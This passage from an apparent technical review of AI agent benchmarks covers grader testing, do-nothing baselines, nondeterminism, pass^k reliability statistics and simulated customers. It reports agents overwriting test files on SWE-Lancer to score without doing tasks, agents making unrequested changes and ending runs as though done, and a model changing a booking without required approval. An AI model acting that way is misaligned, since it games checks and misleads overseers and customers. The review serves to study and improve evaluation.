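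Testers should therefore report the two kinds of fault separately and state how many actions accept keys. A company choosing a model needs the score on faults the model can handle. If most duplicates come from faults it can't handle, the company will gain more by asking its payment or ticket provider for keys.

The hidden outcomes in a test also affect which behavior looks best. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), the simulator returns a timeout without running the tool, so an immediate retry is always safe. A simple agent recovered from 80.9% of faults, compared with 67.3% for one that stopped to reflect, and Gupta suggested that the simpler retry logic was the reason. In Limbo, that logic could charge a customer twice. Lia and Dipta included actions that had already run, and concluded that checking first is the only policy that is always correct. That is true for the two outcomes they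 simulated, but not for a late commit.

Even checking the ledger can't distinguish a sound decision from a lucky one, because an agent that retries blindly gets full credit if the original request happened to fail. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores one decision at a time and replays it under three hidden outcomes: the request failed, is still running, or succeeded but doesn't yet appear in the records. A retry counts as justified only if a valid key protects it or the evidence shows that the original request hasn't taken effect and won't do so later.

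The prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and, in some versions, an extra key that offered no protection. When the prompt called the extra key an "Alternative key string", Luna recovered safely in 39 of 40 decisions. When it called the extra key an "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", Luna recovered safely in 22 of 40 and left the other 18 unresolved. Neither version led to duplicates, so counting duplicates alone would have missed this difference.

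However, a single decision can't show what an agent will do over a whole task. In a supporting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem unresolved in all 128 decisions. In Limbo, where the agent could keep making calls, a model with the same name produced duplicates in 65% of late commits. The studies used different tasks and settings, so the difference in results has several possible causes. A tester who wants to know whether a retry was justified and what the agent eventually did needs to record both.

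Limbo is the work of one author, and its simulated services and twelve templates may not represent the mix of actions in a real company. A different mix could change the exact percentages a great deal. The two propositions don't depend on the mix or the model, so a more capable agent will face the same choice after a late commit on a service without keys.

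## Testing the grader before trusting it

AppWorld's tests passed a run in which the agent paid one coworker twice. Rerunning the tests can't reveal this grading error, because a deterministic grader returns the same result every time it grades the same run.

Repeatability is still worth testing. *ClawMark*, the office-work benchmark, releases a task only after two independent re-runs give identical verdicts and messages. This would expose a grader that reads the real date or relies on the order of an unsorted list. It wouldn't expose one that rejects every correct answer, so *ClawMark* also audits whether the checks match the task. The most direct way to find such errors is to grade runs whose correct verdict the tester already knows.

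### Four runs with known verdicts

For the $40 task, a short script can produce every run in this table without a language model.

| Run | Required verdict | An error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The grader expects the text "40", but the service stores "40.00" |
| No actions at all | Fail | The grader checks only that unrelated records stayed the same |
| The reference solution with one character of the saved link changed | Fail | The grader looks for a link in the note but never compares it with the issued one |
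| A plausible wrong solution, such as charging twice | Fail | The grader looks for a $40 charge but doesn't count the charges |

The reference solution mainly catches false fails, while the other three catch false passes. It comes first because a grader that always returned "fail" would get the other three right.

Corrupting the evidence tests only the checks that the grader already has. If the tester corrupts the value that a check reads and the verdict is still "pass", that check does nothing. A deliberately wrong solution can reveal a missing check, but only for mistakes that the tester thinks of.

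Wang and colleagues ran the reference solution for each of ContractBench's 33 tasks with ten different seeds, and the grader accepted all 330 runs. The order of resources varies with the seed, so these runs could have exposed a task that is solvable only when the order is favorable. They could not reveal whether the grader passes incorrect solutions, because every run was correct.

A grader can produce many false passes. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own ComtradeBench. In this benchmark, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable simulated API, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original deterministic grader compared the number of submitted records with the count in the agent's own report, but did not check the records themselves against the true ones.

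The correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did a set of invented records with a consistent report. An empty file with a tidy report and log scored 0.648. Pairing the correct records with a contradictory report lowered the score by 0.398, so the grader penalized inconsistent reporting but not false data.

Repairing the grader wasn't enough, because the harness itself handled retries, paging and duplicate removal. A script with no language model averaged 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for both Kimi and Claude. When Zhang and colleagues left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Running a simple script is therefore a useful test of the whole benchmark, because if the script does as well as a leading model, the score probably isn't measuring the model.

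If a grader gives a score instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, the tester can require scripted agents to rank in the right order. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop, runs six scripts on every task, including one that does nothing and one that tries every known exploit. Scripts that apply some judgment must outscore one that ships everything. The script that ships everything gets a median of 65% of the best script's score but never reaches the pass mark, which is a good reason not to choose a pass mark by intuition.

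*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of judgment in scientific experiments, adds matched controls. A script that repairs only the numerical solver must fall short on trap tasks, where that repair isn't enough, and do well on controls, where it is. Without the controls, a grader that marked down every solver repair would appear to work.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with an agent that returned empty responses. The agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o.

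The tasks it passed ask for something the company's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also found that for another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader only searches the reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that recited the entire database would pass them.

Few readers would guess that an idle agent, which scores 38%, beats some published agent scores. In the results of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) on 50 airline tasks, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 30%, o3 scored 20%, and at least seven of the 14 configurations scored below 38%. Those agents could still do things that an idle agent can't, and Liu's regrading showed that some of their failures were runs the grader never scored.

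Several groups have repaired τ-bench since then. *SABER* (2025) introduced a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, after finding contradictory booking policies and instructions such as "pay with the credit card" for customers with several cards. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set reports faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the leaderboard now offers the other 26 as a cleaner set. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, merged corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others into its successor, τ³-bench. These corrections fix wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks, and tighten the grading criteria.

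Even after the answer key is corrected, an agent that does nothing can pass tasks where the right response is to refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that many τ²-bench tasks are still of this kind. Testers should at least publish the do-nothing agent's score beside the others.

A do-nothing run can also fail because the grader never checked it. The grader in τ²-bench scores a run only if the agent or the simulated customer ended it. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trained a program to choose an agent's next move, using runs that had been cut short. Handing the task off was the only move that ended a run in a way the grader would score. The program chose it at all 6,771 decisions, which at first looked like a failure to learn. A tester should therefore confirm that the grader checked the do-nothing run before treating its failure as evidence that the grader works.

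### A value that only the right call returns

In one APIFlow-Bench task by Wan and colleagues, a nightly program can no longer fetch readings from a station because its access token has expired. The agent receives the failed request and a truthful error message that explains how to renew the token. The agent must return the live reading and its reference identifier.

The reading is a planted value that the simulated service returns only at the current address and with a renewed token. An outdated address gives different numbers, and a summary page gives a rounded one. To pass, the agent must have the exact value in its saved workspace, and the grader must be able to trace it to the response that should have supplied it. Having the value is therefore good evidence that the agent made the right call. Nearly all the tasks have a planted value, but 28 of the 241 single-job tasks have no task-specific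 state requirements and are graded on the answer and some structural checks.

The receipt link in the $40 task would work in much the same way, because an agent can't forge a valid signature. An agent can write "$40" without charging anyone, so the amount wouldn't work.

The agent must also fill in an answer card, a structured final answer that the grader compares field by field. Wan and colleagues chose this because searching the reply for "48210" would reject "48,210" and accept the right digits if they appeared by coincidence. The card's typed comparison treats 48210, 48,210 and $48,210 as the same amount. But an agent fails if it gives the number only in a sentence or leaves out the reference identifier.

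Wan and colleagues published the answer keys and 44,362 transcripts because a correct answer alone isn't enough to pass. An agent that finds a key during a run still has to make the tool calls. However, developers can still train later models on the published solutions.

### From single jobs to chains

Language models generated the tasks in 13 simulated environments, most of which have a sequence of 20 jobs. Each job became a separate task, and a chain of length *k* covers the first *k* jobs. Tasks had to pass three checks to be kept.

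1. **Grader test.** For each job, an empty run must fail, the reference solution must pass, and the reference solution must fail when the tester corrupts the evidence for each check.
2. **Solvability test.** A model attempts the job ten times in the harness that will later score other models, and at least three attempts must pass.
3. **Replay.** The reference solution for the whole chain must pass from the starting state. Where the last job depends on earlier ones, its solution alone must fail from that state.

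The solver came from a less capable tier than the model that wrote the jobs, which solved them too easily for the results to be informative. If attempts are independent, a job that the solver gets right half the time has about a 95% chance of passing the solvability gate, while one that it gets right a tenth of the time has a 7% chance. The gate therefore removes many jobs that are possible but hard, along with broken ones.

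When a job failed the gate, another model repaired it using the transcripts of the failed attempts. If the job still failed after three rounds of repair and one replacement, the chain ended at the last job that had passed. Two environments ended early this way, at 5 and 14 jobs.

The negative replay runs only the last job's solution and checks that it fails. Otherwise, an agent could pass a 20-job chain by doing one job. For the $40 task, the replay would try to save the receipt link without charging the customer, which must fail because no link exists yet. A separate check blocks a task if a value in the agent's starting files equals an expected answer. Of the 467 tasks, 465 passed replay.

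Wan and colleagues also banned any requirement that an agent could not learn from the API's documentation or a truthful error message. Such hidden requirements can make a benchmark reward reckless guessing. If a service required an undocumented header and its error messages didn't mention it, a reckless agent might guess the header and pass, while a careful agent would report that it was blocked and fail.

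### Errors the automatic tests missed

After all this, a reviewer tried to break the finished grader and found six errors. Two were false fails, in which the grader required a detail that a correct solution didn't have. The other four were false passes, in which an agent could obtain the required value without doing the work that value was supposed to prove. Wan and colleagues fixed all six before scoring any models. They confirmed each fix by checking that the exploit now failed and the correct solution still passed.

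All six were programming mistakes in a grader whose design was sound. The false passes also show a limit of the self-tests. Corrupting a planted value shows that the grader detects a wrong value, but not whether an agent can get the right value by a shortcut. That depends on the simulated service, and someone has to look for the shortcuts.

One reviewer did the audit in a single pass, and there is no record of how much the reviewer tried. The six errors affected four of the benchmark's seven skills, and the other three may have errors that nobody has found.

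Even a well-tested grader is unreliable if the agent can alter it. Zhu and colleagues found that agents on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing any task.

### Eighteen chains that no model passed

On 18 of the 226 chains, all 95 runs (five by each of the 19 models) failed. Yet each of the 18 has a reference solution that passes.

The likely reason is that on these chains the grader also checks some intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. The instructions compress all of a chain's jobs into a single goal. The reference solution joins the solutions to the separate jobs, so it performs those steps anyway.

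A passing reference solution doesn't prove that the instructions are sufficient. Suppose an earlier job in the $40 chain was to mark the ticket "paid". The compressed instructions include only charging the customer and saving the link, but the grader still checks for the mark. The reference solution marks the ticket and passes, while an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails every time.

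The solvability gate couldn't detect this because the solver only attempted individual jobs, not assembled chains. Replay couldn't detect it either, because it uses the reference solution.

Wan and colleagues don't decide whether the 18 chains are unfair or just hard. Seventeen of them are in the two environments where the grader checks intermediate steps. This is consistent with a gap in the instructions, but stricter grading would also make a fair chain harder. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, including one whose instructions specified one database's query language while its tests required another's. Afterward, no task in the set remained unsolved. That precedent makes faulty instructions the better guess here, although only a close look at each chain could confirm it.

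Unanimous failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each model had a 14.6% chance of passing a chain at least once in five tries, all 19 would still fail about 5% of the time. Models from the same developer tend to fail together. If the 19 count as only seven independent models, each model's chance of passing could be as high as 34.8% with the same 5% chance that all fail. The screen also misses some suspect chains, such as one with the same kind of gap that went unflagged because one of its 95 runs passed.

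Including the 18 chains lowers the overall pass rate from 83.7% to 77.0%. Wan and colleagues reported both figures and left the chains in the released benchmark so that others could reproduce the results.

A tester could look for the same fault before release by removing from the reference solution every step the instructions don't require. If the grader rejects the shortened solution, and neither the documentation nor any error message points to the missing step, the instructions need correcting.

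### Right records, wrong answer

In 169 of the 219 failures (77%) on the unflagged 20-job chains, the agent left the correct records and went wrong only on the answer card. It gave a wrong value, omitted a field, or never declared a card. A grader that checked only the state would have passed these runs, raising the pass rate from 74% to 94%.

Of the 169 cases, 167 come from two environments. The published pass rates imply that the other seven environments had 50 failures, only two of which were of this kind. The cases are therefore weak evidence that agents often lose track of their answer at the end of long jobs.

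Such a concentration is a reason to recheck the grader. A wrong number is the agent's mistake, but a right number in a field with an unexpected name may be the result of unclear instructions. Wan and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind, though someone could count them from the published transcripts.

### One model family in several roles

One family of models generated all of APIFlow-Bench's environments. A model from the same family tested whether the jobs were solvable, and another repaired the rejected ones. The benchmark's ranking also includes models from that family.

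Even with a perfectly fair grader, the way jobs are selected and repaired could favor one model family. The gate keeps jobs that this family can solve, and the repairs adjust other jobs until the family can solve them too. An error message that only this family interprets correctly would survive, while one that only other families interpret correctly would probably be rewritten.

Wan and colleagues reply that programs decide every pass, and that the gate selects jobs for being solvable rather than easy. They also point out that the leader on 20-job chains, GPT-5.5, comes from another family. These points don't rule out an advantage, because deterministic grading doesn't remove any bias in how tasks were selected, and the favored family might have ranked even lower on neutral tasks. The ranking on those chains is also too uncertain to settle the question, since every model's margin of error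 overlaps with every other's.

The objection therefore still applies to comparisons between model families, as Wan and colleagues largely accept. It matters less for the finding that long chains are harder than single jobs, which held for every model. Wan and colleagues didn't repeat the solvability test with a model from another family, and they didn't record how many jobs each gate rejected. The most informative experiment would be to generate a second set of tasks with a model from a different family. If each family did relatively better on its own set, the size of that advantage would measure the bias.

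### When the starting data changes

Testers also want to reuse a grader when the records change but the instructions don't. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for 48 tasks on the simulated services from *Agent-Diff*. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote two grading programs per task. Each program reads the records from before and after a run and returns pass, fail or unknown.

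In one task, the agent must assign a garden plot to someone new without changing the plot's status. The starting status was "Active" when the models wrote their programs, and the researchers later changed it to "Dormant". One of Pro's programs had hard-coded "Active" instead of reading the starting status, so it rejected agents that kept "Dormant" and accepted one that changed it.

| Measure | Flash | Pro |
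|---|---|---|
| Programs that judged every outcome correctly on the original data | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
| The same programs after a required value or record changed | 83 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| New programs written for the changed data | 85 of 96 | 87 of 96 |
| Correct outcomes that the reused programs accepted | 90% | 89% |
| Wrong outcomes that the reused programs accepted | 2% | 4% |

The reused programs failed to accept about one in ten correct outcomes, and they accepted wrong outcomes far less often. Reuse caused only some of these errors, since programs written for the new data also made mistakes. Flash's programs showed a similar tendency in a separate comparison, accepting 3.5% of failed states and 77.8% of correct ones. When the same model judged each case afresh, it accepted 31.7% of failed states and 98.6% of correct ones.

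Ning and colleagues added a wrong solution that other testers could easily adopt: they repeated actions that were right for the original data on changed data, where they were wrong. Flash's reused programs accepted 6 of 96 such runs, and Pro's accepted 5. One of the programs that accepted a wrong run had judged all twelve ordinary outcomes of its task correctly.

The verdicts treated as correct in these tests came from the researchers' own reference rules, which could also be wrong. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra, a model from a different developer, judge 195 outcomes without seeing the reference verdicts. It reached a decision on 192 and agreed with the rules on 191 of those.

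An unreliable grader does more harm if an agent acts on its verdicts. Ning and colleagues let grading programs decide whether an agent should stop or keep working. Of the 33 programs that had made no errors on the changed data, 32 led to correct results from both saved starting points the researchers tried, compared with only one of the 11 programs that had made errors.

In one of those cases, the agent had correctly assigned two issues to the current Backend team, but the program rejected the work because it still checked for the old team. The agent then moved both issues to the old team, and the program accepted the result. When the researchers instead gave the agent a neutral message to finish the request and preserve completed work, the agent left the correct assignment alone.

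## Repeated runs and the randomness that remains

Even if a tester resets the services exactly, controls the clock and grades the $40 task with a thoroughly tested program, the same agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, because its model's output can vary from run to run. In many benchmarks a second model plays the customer, and its output can vary too.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

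The same prompt often gets different replies even at temperature zero, which should make replies repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

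The same request can produce different outputs because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip splits up its sums. A busy server can therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Another common explanation is that the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the main cause, since the calculations repeat exactly when the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

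In one experiment, a Qwen3 model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that their order didn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix made the model slower, and a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. It also requires control of the server, which testers don't have when they use a model through a company's API.

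Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, in the same harness. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage point at both temperatures, so testing at zero would have measured a weaker agent than the one people use without making the results more repeatable.

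Perfect repeatability would hide how often an agent succeeds. If an agent passes the $40 task on 70% of attempts, a fully deterministic server would repeat a single attempt every time, so the score would be 100% or 0%.

### Same tools, different arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) removed variation in the environment by using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

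One measure compares the order of tools in two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Another measure compares the arguments at each step. It is the share of values used in either run that appear in both. Similarity averaged 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The final messages were identical less than 5% of the time.

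The agents apparently tended to follow the same procedure with different details, but the way the arguments are compared exaggerates how much the details differ. Suppose one run of the $40 task charges the customer, requests the link and saves it, and another looks up the ticket first and then makes the same three calls. The similarity in tool order is 0.75, because the runs differ by one insertion in a list of four. The argument score is 0, because it is based on comparing calls in the same position, and every pair involves different tools. Yagubyan acknowledges that the measure mixes differences in tool order with differences in arguments.

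Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the tool order was most stable and 61.2% where it was less stable. Variation in arguments had no clear relationship with success. The link with tool order is partly built in, because the test of correctness requires the agent to have used certain tools. The finding about arguments depends on the tasks, since an agent can usually reword an email search without harm but can't safely change even one character of a signed receipt link.

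### The simulated customer

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven customer models. Each task ran once per customer model, so variation between runs accounts for some of this range, but 15 points is too much to attribute to chance alone. In an earlier test with GPT-4o as the agent, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the agent's score differed by nearly 9 points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the customer.

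The customer model broke its own instructions in 24.4% of the successful runs. The most common fault overall was giving information before the agent asked for it. Early disclosure barely changed the agent's pass rate, but in successful runs where it happened, the agent made about one fewer tool call because it had less to find out. The agent then faced an easier conversation than the benchmark's author wrote. The language model that judged these violations missed some of them. It found nothing wrong in 23 of 54 telecom runs where the customer skipped a required action.

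Real customers probably vary more than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, offered more information at the start, and pushed back less when something went wrong. Repeating a task with a simulated customer may therefore understate how much an agent's results would vary with real customers.

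### Defining pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs can answer two different questions. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs passes, which matters if someone checks the results and can keep a good one. pass^k is the chance that all *k* pass, which matters if the agent charges customers unsupervised. Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and passes *c* times. The standard estimates for that task, for any *k* up to *n*, are:

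pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. The following example has two tasks with ten runs each.

| Task | Runs passed | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
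| B | 5 of 10 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Average | | 75% | 99.8% | 50.2% |

Only one of the 252 possible sets of five runs from task B's ten consists entirely of passes, so the task's pass^5 is 1/252.

Raising the average pass rate to the fifth power, instead of calculating each task separately, gives 0.75⁵, or about 24%, less than half the correct figure. This shortcut treats both tasks as though the agent passed each of them 75% of the time, when it always passes one and passes the other half the time. The shortcut gives too low an answer whenever pass rates differ between tasks.

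Two agents with the same average pass rate can differ greatly in reliability. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of single runs. Over eight runs, GLM-5.2's pass^8 was 16%, while Kimi K3's rounded to zero.

### How Thinkingbox isolates and grades each run

Thinkingbox measures this kind of reliability on 507 business tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (2026) describes what happens in each run.

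1. The harness starts new copies of the tool servers and loads the task's starting records.
2. The agent talks to a simulated customer and calls the tools.
3. The harness collects the final records and the agent's last message.
4. A test program gives the verdict.
5. The harness shuts down the servers, even if the run failed.

Each run has its own server processes, so many can go on at once.

In one task, a traveler wants a quiet hotel room. The agent must add the request to the booking and mark the support ticket as solved. The program checks these changes by comparing a hash of the final database with the expected hash. The agent must also say that the room depends on availability. Because it could phrase this in many ways, a model judge answers a yes-or-no question about whether it did so. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have such a question. On the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes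 passes even if it describes them wrongly to the customer.

Inspecting the records revealed many failures that otherwise looked like successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed something, received no error from its last tool call and ended as though the job were done. In 43% of all failures, the agent had made a change nobody asked for.

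GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer in every run at temperature 0.3, so the customer's wording changes from run to run. Two model judges flagged 6.3% of the customer's replies as containing unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags, which suggests a true rate nearer 3%. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% when the agent was Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% when it was GPT-5.2, so using the same customer model doesn't guarantee that every agent gets equally accurate replies.

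### Twenty runs of each task

Each model attempted every task 20 times. Li and colleagues report a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53% for Claude Opus 5, and 57.37% and 17.60% for Kimi-K3. The two pass^20 figures don't seem to use the same formula. Opus 5's equals the share of tasks it passed on all 20 runs, 241 of 507. Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks on all 20 runs, which is 13.41% rather than the reported 17.60%.

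The higher figure for Kimi-K3 comes from an alternative estimate, (*c*/*n*)^*k*. For a task with 19 passes in 20 runs, the standard formula gives a pass^20 of zero and the alternative gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The researchers chose the alternative because it still distinguishes between models on hard tasks, but it tends to be too high. The fair comparison is between 47.53% and 13.41%, so the gap in reliability is wider than the paper's summary implies.

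Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, from November 2026, reports the observed counts and costs. The cost columns show the estimated price of all 10,140 runs divided either by the number of passed runs or by the number of tasks passed on all 20 runs.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Cost per passed run | Cost per task passed all 20 times |
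|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 401 | 241 | $0.475 | $13.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 462 | 128 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 440 | 82 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 360 | 231 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 476 | 68 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 453 | 38 | $0.177 | $24.36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 60.78% | 446 | 107 | $0.139 | $8.00 |

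GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra got the same verdict on all 20 runs for 378 tasks, including those it always failed, while Kimi-K3 did so for only 99. A company that reviews every result might prefer Kimi-K3, which solved more tasks at least once than any other model in the table. A company that lets an agent change records unsupervised would do better with Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, which Microsoft tested later, had a slightly higher average than Opus 5 (67.16%) and passed exactly as many tasks on all 20 runs.

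The last column is useful only for comparing models with the same number of runs. Doubling the runs would double the total cost, and the number of tasks with a perfect record could only stay the same or fall.

An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a true pass rate as low as 86% on that task, at the usual 95% confidence level. Technical errors, on the other hand, can make an agent look less reliable than it is, because Thinkingbox counts them as failures. Such errors ended 63 of 9,157 conversations in an audited sample. At that rate, even a flawless agent would pass all 20 runs on only about 87% of tasks. This effect is far too small to explain Kimi-K3's 13%, but it would matter when comparing two very reliable agents.

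### Training on the verdicts

The trained model in the table learned from the same kind of verdict that Thinkingbox uses for grading, through a method called GRPO. The model attempts each task eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight pass or all eight fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that task. The researchers therefore selected 187 tasks from outside the benchmark that the original model seemed likely to pass sometimes but not always.

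After 50 training steps, the model passed 107 benchmark tasks on all 20 runs, up from 38. The number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446, which could be chance. In one task, a traveler wants to change the room type on a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs. The trained model did not change the booking in any of its 20 runs, and in 19 of them every record matched.

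Microsoft concludes that training made the model more repeatable without widening the range of tasks it could do. The counts are consistent with this, but the benchmark and training tasks share a format, a grading method and a style of simulated customer, and no one has measured whether the gain carries over to unrelated work. Training of this kind also rewards only what the grader checks, so if the grader checks only the records, the model is not rewarded for describing its work accurately.

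### Best of five and all of five

APIFlow-Bench, whose grader checks both the records and a structured answer, ran 19 models five times on each of its 467 tasks. The models differed much less in the share of tasks they passed at least once (85.4% to 92.3%, a 7-point spread) than in the share they passed all five times (42.2% to 86.1%, a 44-point spread). Wan and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a spread of about 7 points on the second measure among 19 equally reliable models, so most of the 44-point spread reflects real differences in reliability.

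GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower when all five runs had to succeed than it did on an average run, while the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower. Keeping only the best of five attempts would hide most of this difference. Doing so is reasonable when an agent drafts a report, but not when it charges a credit card.

The narrow range for the best of five also reflects how easy the tasks are. Most models passed about nine in ten of the single jobs on the first try, so five tries left little room for them to differ. Repeated attempts don't always even out the differences between models. On Thinkingbox, which has harder tasks and more runs, the share of tasks passed at least once ranged from 71% to 94% even among the models in the table above.

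### Why multiplying step rates fails

GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of APIFlow-Bench's single jobs and 72.7% of the runs on chains of 20 jobs. People often estimate the reliability of a long job by multiplying the success rates of its steps, which would give about 35% for these chains (0.949²⁰).

Wan and colleagues compared predicted and observed pass rates more carefully, using each model's pass rate on every job in the chain. They left out the two environments that contained most of the chains no model had passed. For chains of two jobs, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%, but for chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%.

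Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain's grader checks the last job and the earlier results that job depends on, so an agent can skip much of the rest. Half of the passing runs on 20-job chains used 14 tool calls or fewer, less than one per job. The other likely reason is that success on one job is correlated with success on the next. An agent that understands an unfamiliar API well enough to do the first few jobs will probably manage the later ones too.

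The published results don't show how much each reason contributes. Grading every job within each chain would help separate them. If the observed rate then fell close to 41%, the grading would explain most of the gap, and long jobs would fail about as often as the multiplication predicts.

### Why the margins of error are wider than they look

GPT-5.5's 72.7% comes from 55 runs, five in each of 11 worlds (APIFlow-Bench's name for its simulated environments). If the runs were independent, the usual formula would give a 90% interval of about 63% to 83%. But runs in one world share an API, records and instructions. An agent that misreads an instruction in one run may misread it in all five, so the fifth run adds much less information than the first.

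A common formula converts *n* related runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n_eff* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in the same group. The effective sample size is 55 if *ρ* is 0 but only 11 if *ρ* is 1, which makes the interval √5 (about 2.2) times as wide.

Wan and colleagues estimated the interval by resampling. They drew 11 worlds at random, allowing repeats, kept all five runs from each, and calculated the pass rate. They did this 2,000 times and took the range of the middle 90% of results. For GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 45.5% to 90.9%, 2.3 times as wide as the simple formula gives. GPT-5.5's score is exactly 8/11, which would fit an agent that always passed in eight worlds and always failed in three.

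The intervals of all 19 models overlap, so the ranking on these chains is uncertain. The models may still differ in quality. Because they all faced the same worlds, comparing two models world by world would remove the variation that comes from some worlds being harder, and could detect a difference that isn't visible from the separate intervals.

Thinkingbox has the same problem on a larger scale. The variance of a model's average score over *M* tasks with *n* runs each is roughly:

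(*τ*² + *w*/*n*) / *M*

*τ*² measures how much the true pass rate differs between tasks, and *w* is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs shrink only the second term. Treating Claude Opus 5's 10,140 runs as independent would give a 95% interval of 65.6% to 67.4%. Resampling whole tasks gives 62.8% to 70.2%, about four times as wide. To narrow it much further, the researchers would need more tasks.

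The right interval depends on the question. Someone asking only how Opus 5 performs on these 507 tasks can ignore *τ*², because the question covers no other tasks. A company that wants to predict performance on its own work needs to include *τ*², and even that wider interval may be too narrow, because tasks in the same Thinkingbox domain share a policy and a set of tools. Opus 5's pass rate ranged from 50% in travel to 81% in retail. For a company outside the five domains, the sample size may be better measured as five domains than as 507 tasks or 10,140 runs.

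## Where programs, people and model judges disagree

Running more tasks narrows the margin of error around a pass rate, but it can't correct a grader that is consistently wrong about which runs passed. A tester can only check the grader's verdicts by comparing them with another judgment, usually a person's.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) compared expert verdicts with the official ones on four well-known tests of tool use. Three experts reviewed the full records of 496 runs, which took about 11 minutes of expert time per run. Their verdict differed from the official one on 92 runs, or 18.5%. Programs and model judges both made mistakes, including false passes and false fails. Scores on LiveMCPBench, one of the two tests with a model judge, ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 evaluations of the same setup.

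*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) instead compares model judges with a program. It argues that using another model as the reference would raise the same doubts as the judges themselves, and that people couldn't grade all 321,648 evaluations. But a judge loses marks whenever it correctly accepts a run that the program wrongly rejects, so the comparison is useful only where the program is known to be right.

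### What programs grade badly

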